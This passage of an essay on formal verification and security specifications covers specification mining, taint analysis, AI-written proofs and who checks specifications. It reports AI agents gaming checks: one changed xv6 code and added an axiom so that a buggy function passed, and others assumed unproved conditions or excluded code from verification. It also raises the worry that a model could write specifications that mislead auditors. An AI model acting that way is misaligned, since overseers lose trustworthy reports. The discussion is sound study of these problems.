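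Limiting an attacker's profit also doesn't limit the depositors' losses. In the original example, the depositors lose twice as much as the trader gains. With the smaller flash loan, a trader who deposits all 167 ether and covers the shortfall loses 20,000 dollars, and the depositors still lose about 13,000. Babel and colleagues consider only attackers who seek a profit, which would exclude one who accepts a loss, as Qubic did. A specification that limited the depositors' losses would apply whatever the attacker's motives. Its author would need to know whose money to protect and which price to use when measuring losses.

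That price may come from a market that the model doesn't include. Suppose that the lending contract uses an average price of 1,000 dollars, the pool's price is also 1,000, and ether has just fallen to 700 on a centralized exchange. A trader can buy ether there for 700 and borrow 750 against it, without manipulating anything. This opportunity doesn't exist in a model that contains only the pool and the lending contract.

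An attacker may also benefit in ways that the model leaves out. Babel and colleagues modelled a vote in which influence depends on how much money people commit when the vote is held. Using their tool, they found that a borrower can win when *x* > *z* − *y*, where *x* is the amount available as a flash loan, *y* is the amount committed in favour and *z* is the amount committed against. To make winning count as profit, they had to add a contract that pays out on a bet that the vote will pass.

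## Specifications extracted from code or written by language models

People wrote almost all the specifications discussed so far, and several depended on what those people knew about attackers. A program that extracted specifications from existing software might not need this knowledge. Researchers began trying this on a large scale around 2001, assuming that working software mostly does what it should.

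### Learning from common practice

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues searched the Linux and OpenBSD kernels for errors without first listing the rules that kernel code has to follow. If a kernel calls `unlock` after 999 of its 1,000 calls to `lock`, the two calls probably belong together, even if nobody wrote that rule down, and the one exception is probably a mistake.

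To separate rules from coincidences, let *n* be the number of places where a supposed rule applies and *e* the number that follow it. Engler and colleagues ranked possible errors by the score

*z* = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*),

which measures how many standard deviations *e*/*n* lies above 90%. The locking rule scores 10.4, whereas a pattern that holds in three places out of four scores −1. The researchers read the reports from the top of the list and stopped when too many were false alarms.

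One of their checkers looked for functions whose callers usually test whether the call failed, and reported the callers that didn't. It found 195 errors and produced 37 false alarms, so 84% of the reports they counted were correct. In 116 cases, the researchers hadn't known that the function could fail.

Other rules concern the order of calls. A server typically calls `socket`, `bind` and `listen` to prepare for network connections, then `accept` for each connection, and finally `close`. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that learns such rules by recording the calls that programs make as they run. It groups calls that concern the same connection, builds a diagram of which call may follow which, and removes steps that rarely occur, so it can still learn the rule if a program occasionally omits `close`. According to Bodík's project page, *Specification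 Mining*, one reason to learn from runs instead of source code is that runs contain fewer bugs.

They tested the tool on copying and pasting in X11, a windowing system. Under X11's conventions, a program that claims the current selection must pass on the time of the event that prompted it, such as a mouse click. The team learned a rule from one program, checked the next program against it, and had an expert look at each failure before they extended the rule. Of the 15 programs they checked, 11 failed:

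- Two had bugs.
- Three broke the rule harmlessly, because they used the mechanism for something other than copying and pasting.
- Six were correct, but the rule was still too narrow to allow what they did.

The final rule closely matched the written convention. But when the team trained the tool on all the programs together, the tool didn't find the rule because too many of the recordings violated it.

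Both methods assume, as Engler and colleagues put it, that "Programmers are usually right." The Wi-Fi handshake is a counterexample, because clients that followed the standard before 2017 could reinstall their session key. A tool that learned from those clients would have accepted reinstallation as the rule and might have reported the first patched client as an error.

### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

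Many security rules concern data from outsiders. Suppose a website inserts whatever a visitor types into this database command:

```
SELECT * FROM Students WHERE username = '...'
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` creates a condition that is always true, and may receive every student's record. To detect such errors automatically, a tool needs a list of three kinds of functions. Sources bring in untrusted data, sinks can do damage with it, and sanitisers make it harmless. In a method called taint analysis, the tool then searches for paths from a source to a sink that bypass every sanitiser.

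*Merlin*, by Livshits, Nori and colleagues, infers which functions are sources, sinks and sanitisers from the way data flow through a program. If nearly all paths from a known source to a known sink go through the function `Cleanse`, then `Cleanse` is probably a sanitiser, and a path that avoids it is probably a vulnerability. Nori's *Specification Inference and Invariant Generation* explains that Merlin works with probabilities because bugs make the evidence contradictory. The researchers' slides, *Specification Inference for Explicit Information Flow Problems*, report more than 300 new vulnerabilities in ten deployed web applications.

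This kind of inference must start from some labels, which supply its knowledge of attacks. Without them, it could explain any program by assuming that no data are dangerous.

Engler and colleagues' security checker looks for inconsistent handling of memory addresses in kernel code. A kernel must not directly use an address supplied by an ordinary program, because a hostile program could choose one that crashes the machine or gives the program control of it. The kernel has to copy the data with special routines instead. If kernel code passes an address to one of these routines in one place and uses it directly in another, at least one of the two is wrong. The checker found 35 security holes, with 19 false alarms. It could also compare functions that do the same job in different device drivers. In one such group, 55 functions treated the address as dangerous and two used it directly.

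The researchers had to list the special routines by hand, 4 for OpenBSD and 28 for Linux. Those routines existed only because kernel programmers knew that programs might supply hostile addresses. The checker applied this knowledge in about 6,500 places, but call counts alone could not have revealed why the routines mattered.

Variable names can also indicate which data is sensitive. CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool, has a rule against writing secrets to log files. According to *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023), the rule recognises secrets by matching variable names against hand-written patterns. It would probably treat a variable called `password` as secret, but not one called `x` with the same contents. The rule therefore depends on programmers knowing what is sensitive and choosing names that reveal it.

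### Contracts from processor designs

A leakage contract, which specifies what a processor may reveal through side channels, can be extracted with less help. In *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024), Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke did this for Ibex and CVA6, two open-source processors. They start with a template that lists possible leaks, test cases that each compare two runs, and the processor's design. Simulating the design shows which pairs of runs an attacker could tell apart. A search then chooses leaks from the template that account for all of those pairs and as few others as possible.

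Reineke's toy processor divides faster if the divisor is 0 or 1. In this example, the template contains three possible leaks. The last three columns of the table show whether each leak would distinguish the two runs.

| Two runs | Does the time differ? | Reveals the dividend | Reveals the divisor | Reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/7 and 100/1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
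| 100/7 and 100/9 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 100/7 and 50/7 | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the last leak matches the measured times in every row, so the search selects it.

On the real processors, the method found subtle, undocumented leaks. However, a contract based on tests can omit a leak that no test triggers. LeaSyn, the tool in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*, produces contracts that the design is guaranteed to satisfy. It produced contracts for six processors in less than 48 hours, and these were significantly more precise than earlier contracts written by people or generated by programs.

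Neither method needs an example of an attack. Both also avoid the main weakness of learning from common practice, because the contract describes what the hardware does without assuming that the hardware is right. If every chip leaks its divisors, the contract includes that leak as a warning to programmers.

People still choose the template and what the attacker can observe. LeaSyn's attacker sees when each instruction finishes. If the template lacks a leak needed to explain a difference in those times, no combination of its leaks will fit, so the researchers will notice. They won't notice a missing leak that affects only power consumption, because the attacker in the model doesn't measure it.

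### Language models as a source of labels

A language model can supply labels that would otherwise take an expert. IRIS, a system introduced in 2024, does this for Java programs in three steps, which *vEcho* (2026) summarises:

1. The model reads descriptions of the functions a program uses and labels sources and sinks.
2. CodeQL uses the labels to search for dangerous paths.
3. The model examines each path and tries to discard false alarms.

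In a collection of known vulnerabilities, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55, while CodeQL with its standard labels found 27. IRIS also raised fewer false alarms, according to *Less Is More* (2026). Both searches used CodeQL, so the comparison shows how much a search can depend on its labels, although it dates from a much older generation of models.

Merlin needs many uses of a function, but a language model may recognise from the function's name or description that it returns text typed by a visitor, even if the program calls it only once. A mistake that every programmer in a project makes therefore needn't end up in the specification.

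The model can do this because it learned from human writing, which includes explanations of attacks and advice on preventing them. The training data now supplies the knowledge of attackers that Engler and colleagues put into a short list. A language model probably also learns models of people from human text, so it is no substitute for a prover that has none. The language model could still write the labels for people to check, and the prover would receive only the finished list.

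Labels alone cover only some kinds of error. *QLCoder* (2025) points out that IRIS relies on a limited set of templates taken from CodeQL's own queries. *ARQ* (2026) adds that taint analysis can't express most of the rules that matter for C and C++, such as the rule against using memory after releasing it. Newer systems therefore have the model write the entire query, which specifies the pattern of code to look for.

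QLCoder gives this job to an AI agent with access to programming tools. MoCQ, the system in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025), shows the model a reduced version of the query language and returns feedback on its attempts, for up to 1,000 rounds per experiment. MoCQ's queries did better than CodeQL's built-in ones, both with CodeQL's labels and with labels from IRIS. QLCoder's results got worse when its agent could compile and run queries without restriction, because it did so too often.

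A missing label or a poor query makes a search miss some bugs, but few people would treat a search that finds nothing as a guarantee. An omission in the specification for a proof is more serious, because the proof will still succeed and users may rely on it.

### Specifications that accept the wrong program

Language models can also turn a description in ordinary language into a specification for a proof. Suppose that someone asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a model proposes this requirement:

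For every position *i* in the result, result[*i*] = list[*i*] + 1.

*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) uses a specification like this one to show how easily one can omit a requirement. The specification checks only that each number in the result is 1 more than the number at the same position in the original list. A function that adds 1 to every number and then drops the last one satisfies it. So does a function that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no positions to check. The specification also has to require that the result is as long as the original list.

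A person could make the same omission, and a proof checker would accept the proof either way. The usual safeguard is human review, which the SymCrypt verification team still considers necessary. But Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits applies to such reviews, because a model that has learned what people find convincing may produce an incomplete specification that looks complete to reviewers.

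A more mechanical safeguard is to change the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand with IronFleet. Ji and Xu, in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, automated the idea in a tool called FAST:

1. FAST makes a small change to the code, for instance by replacing 1 with 0 or "and" with "or".
2. It runs the verifier. If the proof fails, the specification has ruled out the change.
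3. If the proof succeeds, FAST runs the program's ordinary tests. A failed test suggests that the specification has omitted something the programmers wanted.
4. If the tests succeed too, a person has to decide whether the change matters.

The tests are a second record of what the programmers intended. A specification may leave some choices open on purpose. One for sorting a list, for example, shouldn't prescribe a particular method. A failing test is evidence that the specification left a choice open by mistake.

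Ji applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, a set of smart contracts for payments, and to s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS. For s2n there were too many possible changes to try them all, so FAST spent 72 hours building on those that came closest to passing verification.

| | Diem | s2n |
|---|---|---|
| Places where FAST could change the code | 404 | 6,772 |
| Changed programs that passed verification | 16 | 348 |
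| Cases that Ji examined | 16 | 22 |
| Confirmed gaps in the specification | 13 | 21 |

Ji gave priority to the s2n cases that had failed a test, so the figures don't mean that nearly all 348 cases were gaps. Six of the 21 confirmed gaps were in code that no test exercised, so only a person could identify them. One of the three harmless changes in Diem had no effect on the result, and the other two altered a value that was multiplied by zero.

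One of the gaps in Diem's specification was a security hole. Each transaction has to increase a counter in the sender's account by 1, and FAST changed the 1 to 0. The proof still succeeded, although without the increase an attacker might be able to resubmit an old payment, much like the recorded "open" message for the garage door. An ordinary test caught the change because it expected the counter to go up. The developers closed the gap by adding one clause. FAST found it by changing numbers, without any information about replay attacks.

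*IronSpec* combines several such methods and helped find ten errors in the specifications of six verified codebases. It changes specifications automatically, and developers also write proofs to test them. For the list function, a developer could try to prove that the specification rejects [1, 2] as the result for [0, 1, 2]. The attempt would fail and reveal the missing requirement about length. The same checks work whether a person or a language model wrote the specification.

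Tests, examples and reviewers can reveal an omission in a specification only if they cover what it leaves out. Suppose a tool rewrites SymCrypt's remainder function in a form that may leak a key through its running time. The proof and every test of the result still succeed, so a reviewer has to decide whether the change matters. A reviewer who doesn't know about timing leaks will probably dismiss it as harmless.

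## The cost of specifications and proofs, and who writes them

Proofs usually take far more work than specifications, which suggests a division of labour. People would write the specification, including any requirements about timing or secrets, and a prover that has no models of people would write the proofs. Whether this is practical depends on how well the two jobs can be separated.

### What seL4 and xv6 cost

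The table compares two accounts of the work on seL4, one from Murray and colleagues (2013) and one from *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014). The second is based on a week-by-week tally of each contributor's effort on the security proofs. A person-month is one person's work for a month.

| Work | 2013 figure | 2014 figure |
|---|---|---|
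| Functional correctness | 25 person-years | 20.5 person-years |
| Integrity | 10 person-months | 7.4 person-months |
| Information flow, in total | 51 person-months | 40.7 person-months |
| – new scheduler | 2 | 1.8 |
| – revising the specification and repairing older proofs | 23 | 18.5 |
| – information-flow proof itself | 26 | 20.4 |

In both accounts, information flow took about a sixth as much work as functional correctness, and 45% of that work went into revising the specification and repairing the proofs that depended on it. The abstract specification has 4,970 lines and the C code 8,830. The information-flow proof has 27,756 lines, or 5.6 for each line of the specification. By 2014, seL4's specifications and proofs totaled 480,000 lines, about 54 for each line of C.

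Writing seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months, while the correctness proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Most of the remaining time went into general tools. On these figures, people who wrote only the specification would do about 3% of the work on the specification and proofs.

The 4-month figure understates the specification work, because the time recorded for proofs includes a lot of it. The first of the two main correctness proofs took 8 person-years, and 80% of that went into invariants, which are statements that must be true whenever the kernel finishes an operation, such as that no capability refers to a deleted object. Somebody had to think of these statements before anyone could prove them. The 4 months also exclude the design of the kernel, which was part of 2 person-years of work on a prototype.

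A more recent project took much less time. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write the proofs that verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a model of an eight-core computer. It implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

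The work took 102 days, including building the framework behind it. That is less than seven person-months, even if both researchers did nothing else. The result has 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq), or about 240 for each line of the kernel.

The comparison with seL4 isn't entirely fair. The xv6 proof covers devices that write to memory directly, which seL4's proofs exclude. But it doesn't show that one process can't observe another's data, so the 102 days don't include anything comparable to seL4's information-flow work.

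### What AI provers can do in 2026

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models on 181,887 individual steps from seL4's proofs. To prove a new theorem, their system works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries them. Simple rules repair some of the steps that fail, for example by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with a similar name that exists.
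3. Two tools look for counterexamples in the results, and the search drops any result that has one.
4. The search continues from the most promising results.
5. If it runs out of attempts, an older automatic prover called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

For one theorem about arithmetic overflow, the model suggested 8,445 steps. Removing duplicates and results with counterexamples left about 2,250.

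A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted the complete proof. The best version proved 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, but most of these were easy. The original proofs of the theorems it proved make up only 36.2% of the proof lines in the benchmark. The success rate fell to about 20% for theorems whose original proof was longer than 10 lines.

One experiment by He and colleagues is relevant to a prover without models of people. Before training on seL4, the same models proved at most 0.1% of the theorems with this search. Afterwards they proved nearly 60%, even without Sledgehammer. What they had learned from ordinary text was almost useless on its own. The new training data consisted of proof steps, which contain hardly anything about people. But none of the models was trained from scratch, so the ordinary text may still have helped.

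*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, a system that writes a whole proof at once. It receives the theorem and the definitions and lemmas that the proof is likely to need. A proof counts if Isabelle accepts it, nothing remains to be proved, and it contains no placeholder that tells Isabelle to skip a gap. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 51.67%. The two teams tested different theorems, so this result doesn't show that AutoReal is the weaker system.

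AutoReal also generates an English explanation of each step, so that engineers can inspect and repair its proofs. Explaining something well requires some idea of what readers find clear, so a prover without models of people would be poorly suited to this. The explanations don't affect whether the proof checker accepts a proof.

Both systems try to prove theorems that people have already stated. For example, seL4 has a lemma that swapping two valid capabilities leaves no dangling references. Its proof takes three lines, but somebody first had to realise that a larger proof would need it. The success rates therefore don't measure how much of a new project these systems could do.

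Other systems give a general coding agent more freedom. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) let an agent choose its own strategy. The agent proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. In *RAIN* (2026), the model similarly explores the project and repairs its own proofs while the surrounding software checks them.

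### 49,280 proofs and a wrong key

In the projects described so far, people decided what to prove. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write code, specifications and proofs for a collection of security software, including encryption algorithms and a TLS 1.3 client. The agents used SPARK, a version of Ada for critical software. Its verifier, GNATprove, breaks a proof into small obligations, such as showing that an index never runs past the end of an array. When an obligation failed, the agent used the error message to revise the code or its annotations.

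GNATprove confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, but most of the software has a fairly weak guarantee. The proofs show that a few components, such as the AES cipher, compute the right result. For the protocols and the post-quantum algorithms, they mostly show only that the program won't fail with a run-time error.

The claim that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than verification by hand rests on one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a similar implementation of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum algorithm. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives a factor of 40. The factor falls to about 20 when review and the instructions that the agents relied on are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only.

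Several problems got past the verifier:

| Problem | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| FrodoKEM's encoder was right only for the smallest parameter set | Official test values for the larger sets |
| The SSH code combined two inputs to a key in the wrong order | A connection to OpenSSH, an independent program |
| The agent told GNATprove to assume conditions that it couldn't prove | Human review |

The SSH standard computes each session key from a secret *K*, a digest *H*, a letter *X* and a session number, in that order. The agent's code put *X* before *H*. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The handshake also succeeded, because it depends only on *H*, but the first encrypted packet failed. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have computed the same wrong key, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed. Finding it takes interface knowledge, because the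 order is a convention set by the standard.

The proofs did not cover timing either. Philipp tested for leaks with separate tools and made the agent repeat its work until the code passed.

### Questions that a failed proof raises

People can't always finish a specification before a prover starts work, because a failed proof may show that the specification is wrong. During the first main correctness proof for seL4, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the more detailed one below it. According to Klein and colleagues, about half of these concerned bugs in the design. The others made the proof easier, and the verification team discussed them with the kernel's designers, who could predict their effect on the kernel's speed. The next proof led to 34 more changes that recorded limits of the C code, such as the largest permitted identifier for an address space.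 Whether such a limit is acceptable depends on what users want to run.

A simple example shows why the owner has to be involved. Suppose a garage door's specification says that the door opens only on a command from the owner. The prover reports a counterexample in which somebody inside pulls the emergency release and the door opens. There are three ways to make the theorem true:

- Change the product by removing the release.
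- Change the specification to allow the release.
- Add the assumption that nobody ever pulls it.

The prover can find the counterexample and prove each of the revised theorems without any information about why someone would pull the handle. The second theorem is the sensible choice because people get trapped in garages, but that reason is not part of any of the proofs. The seL4 team used all three kinds of remedy for information flow.

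Sometimes a counterexample is enough to show how a specification should be corrected. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a proof, written mostly by AI agents, that a complicated processor design does only what a simpler description allows. The paper reports that the agents found examples where the two disagreed because of a mistake in a specification, and proposed the right correction. They didn't need to ask what users wanted, because people had already decided that the design had to conform to the simpler description.

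In other cases, agents avoided having to prove the code correct. When an agent working on xv6 couldn't prove that a function for creating files was correct, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. The function had a bug that the agent hadn't noticed. In Philipp's project, agents stopped assuming unproved conditions when told not to, but they then excluded code from verification in many places. Philipp couldn't forbid all such exclusions, because some code, such as the code for network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

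These agents were trained on human text, so the lack of a model of people can't explain their behaviour. They more likely behaved this way because the task rewarded a successful check. A prover without models of people could have the same incentive, so its operators would still need to check that it had not changed the theorem or added assumptions. Software can do part of this checking, as in the xv6 project, which automatically lists every axiom that its main theorem uses.

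Reporting every counterexample to the owner also raises the problem of which to report first. Suppose a website's specification says that visitors can't learn anything about other customers, and the prover finds 200 violations. One reveals that a username is taken, and another reveals a password. The prover could report the shortest violation first, but to report the most serious first, it would need information about the harm each could cause.

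Kaashoek and Zeldovich sometimes asked for proofs that they expected to fail, because the point of failure showed them what their specification had missed. They also had to stop agents that spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. In three cases, a workable specification took three attempts. They write that their incomplete understanding of what they were asking for was the underlying problem each time.

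Most of these interventions had nothing to do with people. For example, the agents described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. This required a better mathematical description of the software, which a future prover might find by itself. As with the light bulb, nobody has to trust such intermediate specifications, so people could leave them to the prover and keep control of the main theorem. They might still have to revise that theorem when a proof fails.

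### What the prover could learn from the specification

The proposal is meant to keep knowledge of people out of the prover, but a detailed specification inevitably contains some, and how much depends on the subject. If an information-flow policy for seL4 gives the partitions numbers instead of names, it reveals to the prover that somebody wants to hide partition 3's contents from partition 5, but not what the contents are or why they should be hidden. A specification that limits how often thieves can guess a customer's PIN would reveal more if it included a table of popular PINs.

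The xv6 theorem shows that a formal statement can omit the reason for a rule. Once a user runs an untrusted program in a sandbox with the `seccomp` command, the theorem allows any console output until the machine restarts. The researchers added this exception partly because the program could print a fake command prompt and mislead the user. Proving the theorem requires the exception but not this reason for it.

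A prover would probably learn more about people from conversations about failed proofs than from the specification. The instructions that Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave their agents were about three times as long as their paper. Much of that was surely technical, but an owner who answers hundreds of questions about which leaks are acceptable also shows the prover what humans prefer. Owners could limit this by sending back only a revised formula, though a capable prover could still compare versions and see what the owner changed. The prover would learn far less than it could from a library of human writing, but it would be learning about the people who will audit its work, which is what worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

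### Who checks the specification

One reason to have people write specifications is that they know what is at stake. Another is that a system that writes both the code and the specification may put the same mistake into both, as probably happened with FrodoKEM's encoder. Philipp's collection includes one component that avoids this, a data structure for which a person wrote the code and the specification. The proof therefore checks the code against a requirement that the prover had no part in choosing.

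The main objection is that people would have too much to read even if proofs were easy to produce. Philipp expects the bottleneck to move from writing software to specifying it and reviewing the specification against the relevant standard. seL4's abstract specification is a little more than half as long as its C code. At the same ratio, a program of a million lines would need a specification of about 560,000 lines. If a reviewer could check 50 lines an hour, reading it once would take more than five years of full-time work.

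A short main theorem can reduce this burden. To rely on the guarantee for `echo hello world`, users only need to know what the theorem allows on the console and trust the model of the computer. This works because the theorem concerns what appears on the console. By contrast, the information-flow theorem for seL4 concerns what each partition can observe, and Murray and colleagues explain that its meaning depends on the kernel's abstract specification, so a reviewer who wants to know which leaks it rules out must understand a good part of those 4,970 lines.

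The review may also take less work if people write only the parts of a specification that differ between systems. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that provers can read. The correct order of inputs to an SSH key would then be part of every proof about SSH, and experts would have to check it only once. Each owner would still have to decide which programs on a machine may share data, because no general standard could include that.

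For standards that exist only in prose, Philipp suggests having several independent agents write implementations and tests from the same text. If one agent put *X* before *H* and another didn't, their programs would fail to communicate, and a person could look up the right order. This wouldn't help if all the agents misread a sentence the same way, which is more likely if they were trained on similar data.

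## What each specification writer had to know

Reviewers of a security specification have to guess which missing fact could let an attacker in. The eight verified or certified systems offer some guidance, because what each specification relied on and lacked is fairly clear in hindsight.

| System | What the attacker may do | Knowledge the specification used | What broke or was left out | Knowledge that would close the gap |
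|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | Send any packets | Interfaces, a little about stakes | Configuration port, voltage drops | Interfaces, physics |
| seL4 | Run any code in every partition, all in collusion | Interfaces, stakes | Devices that write to memory, timing, Rowhammer | Interfaces, physics |
| CompCert and SECOMP | CompCert: nothing. SECOMP: take over any compartment that goes wrong | Interfaces, and stakes for SECOMP | Hostile linked code, passwords left in memory | Interfaces, stakes |
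| Wi-Fi and TLS 1.3 | Read, drop, replay and build messages | Interfaces, stakes | Reinstalled keys, reflected messages | Interfaces |
| Constant-time code | Observe branches, addresses and some operands | Physics, stakes | Speculative execution, prefetchers, clock speed | Physics |
| Smart cards and INTEGRITY-178B | Measure and disturb a chip, or attack a kernel from one partition | Interfaces, physics, stakes | ROCA, EUCLEAK, the systems around the kernel | Mathematics for ROCA, physics for EUCLEAK, stakes for the kernel |
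| Consensus protocols | Control a limited number of participants completely | Interfaces, and a guess about how many will misbehave | Shared bugs, bribes, selfish mining | Physics, incentives |
| Lending contracts | Call the contracts in any order | Interfaces, stakes | Prices that a borrower can move | Interfaces, and incentives to choose an averaging period |

Most of the gaps concern interfaces or physics. Understanding incentives would have helped mainly with consensus protocols and lending contracts, where participants can earn money by misbehaving.

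ROCA fits none of the four kinds of knowledge, because the missing fact was a piece of mathematics.

The table is weaker evidence than it may look. These systems are famous and heavily studied, so they may not be typical. After an attack, it is also easy to name what the specification writer needed to know to prevent it, but we learn little from this about the gaps nobody has found yet.

### The argument that nobody has to model attackers

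The case against needing any knowledge of minds has four premises:

1. A prover needs only a formal statement.
2. A formal statement can cover every attacker who acts through a given interface.
3. Which interfaces and leaks exist is a matter of engineering and physics.
4. The owners supply what the system should protect.

The premise about formal statements alone settles the question for the prover. The premises about interfaces, leaks and owners are meant to settle it for the specification's author too, and they are easier to dispute.

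### Wrong and missing statements

One objection is that a prover can prove code correct against a wrong specification. Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy in a public dispute with the developers of the cryptographic library libcrux, reports that the library's formal specification of ML-KEM defined a different function from the one in the official standard. The error dates from the first version of the specification file, in August 2024. The developers had set the proof checker to accept without proof that the code matched the specification, although a status file listed that part as verified.

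Symbolic Software adds that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the specification's incorrect mathematics. But if the code followed the standard, nobody could have completed those proofs, and trying would probably have exposed the error. The writer could correct the specification by consulting the standard, without making any assumptions about attackers.

A specification can also be missing. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had proved correct. A tester ran it 105 million times on generated inputs and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. Weissenbacher (2026) notes that the tester found no memory errors in the application code and attributed one of the bugs, a denial of service, to "a missing specification". To add that specification, its writer only has to want the program to keep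 running no matter what file it receives.

The premise still holds, because in both cases the error was in the statement, not the prover. What the statement's writer has to know is a separate question.

### Every attacker at an interface

*Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols*, a thesis by Max von Hippel, tests whether any attacker who controls one component can break a protocol. Von Hippel replaces that component with a process he calls a daisy, which can send or receive any message that the component's interface permits, in any order and any number of times, before it returns to normal behaviour. A model checker then searches the system's possible runs for one that violates the specification. If it finds one, the tool Korg turns it into a concrete attacker.

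Von Hippel proves that this method finds an attack whenever the model contains one that eventually stops, provided that the model checker is sound and complete. If the search finds nothing, the model therefore contains no such attack, and he used this to confirm that a patch for SCTP closed a known vulnerability. The specification writer doesn't need to know what anyone would gain by violating the specification.

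A specification writer has to decide where the attacker sits, because a protocol may be safe from an attacker in one position and not in another. In von Hippel's model of SCTP, an attacker away from the path between two machines can send them messages but doesn't know the tag that identifies their connection. An attacker on the path can read the tag and drop any messages they choose.

Basin and Capkun, whose 2012 article appears in the slides *12 reflections on security by design*, hold that a system's security can be evaluated only against a model of the adversary, which they define as a description of the adversary's capabilities. They say the main reason to study attacks is to refine this model. A position on the network is a capability, so their definition doesn't require knowledge of motives. Their advice to learn from attacks is harder to reconcile with the argument, because people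 devise most attacks. Software such as Korg and Revizor can devise some, although people chose the interfaces and the observations.

### How attackers exploit assumptions

The specification writer has to know the system's interfaces and leaks, even though these may well be facts of engineering and physics. Böhme lists nine reasons why nobody can guarantee that a large system is secure, and several of them concern facts of this kind. Attackers can exploit a missing property, a false assumption or a detail that the model omits.

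One of his examples is a study by Bognar and colleagues of two designs for running sensitive code in isolation, both of which had security proofs. They identified nine assumptions and found an attack for each. The designers had assumed, for instance, that all components used keys of the same size, and that software would resume an interrupted program only once. An engineer could check both assumptions without thinking about who might attack.

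The seL4 kernel had a similar gap. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month of the developers' warning about uncleared registers, Anna Lyons found such a channel on a processor that the proofs already covered. The kernel didn't reset a piece of processor state that two special instructions can set and test, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The team then proved a confidentiality property for a detailed model of Arm's instructions, which made them more confident that they had missed no other state. Finding the first channel took Lyons's insight, but a prover could have done the follow-up search for other missed state.

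Even a known requirement can be hard to make concrete. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, asks what it would mean to enforce constant-time execution. Engineers could disable speculative execution or count cache hits, but neither would cover every optimisation that depends on a secret.

Böhme also presents Spectre as evidence that seL4 needed a property nobody had recognised. That is only partly fair, because the seL4 team had explicitly put timing out of scope five years earlier. They knew timing could reveal secrets, but they didn't know about the method Spectre uses.

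Böhme's remedy is to treat a proof as one step in a loop. After verifying the software, researchers attack the real system. If they succeed, they correct the software, the assumptions, the properties or the logic, then verify everything again. The loop doesn't require a model of anyone's mind, and machines could do much of the attacking. But somebody still has to make the effort, and Böhme argues that a system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

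Incentives also affect how soon a false assumption is found, which the table doesn't show. From 2019, two brokers paid a steady 2.5 to 3 million dollars for a complete attack on an Android phone or iPhone, and a third has since offered 20 million. The owners of a phone system can therefore expect many people to test its assumptions. A false assumption in the proof of an obscure industrial controller may go unnoticed for decades because nobody has a reason to look for it. Even if the theorem is the same, the controller's assumptions deserve less trust.

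### Security as a property of people

Alexandra Michael argues in a February 2026 essay for UW PLSE, the University of Washington's programming languages group, that one can define security only in context, which includes where people use a program, who they are and why they use it. A messaging app has to keep messages secret and unaltered, while for an online marketplace, staying available may matter more. She concludes that security is "a property of people, and their goals, needs, and rights", and disputes the premise that owners simply supply what the system should protect.

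Michael accepts that a program which meets its specification will always meet it, but she argues that the specification may stop matching what people need, and then somebody has to change it and redo the proof. She asks whether adversaries run a program on the same machine, have physical access or work from a distance. These questions concern position and ability, and she does not require an account of attackers' psychology.

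Her objection is strongest when the owner isn't the person at risk. Suppose a landlord installs verified electronic locks. The specification lets only the tenant and the landlord open each flat, and lets only the landlord read the record of when the door opened. A prover could establish that the locks meet this specification. But if the landlord uses the record to follow a tenant's movements, the tenant is less safe than she was with an ordinary key. A specification writer who consulted only the owner would never have listed the landlord as an adversary.

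If the specification writer also consults the tenant and gives the prover a different statement, the prover still needs no model of people, but the writer does. The writer mostly has to learn about the people who need protection, but learning whom they need protection from partly means learning about adversaries.

Owners may also be unable to say what they want. Von Hippel, Dougherty and colleagues (2026), in *how to solve secure program synthesis*, call security a "social construct" because nobody can define it without knowing which behaviours the user wants. They expect defining it to remain difficult even as proofs become easier to produce. It is fairly clear that a trading platform should process every transaction exactly once, but much less clear what a note-taking app must never do. They suggest tools that show people varied examples of a program's behaviour, ask which ones are bad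 and infer a specification from the answers.

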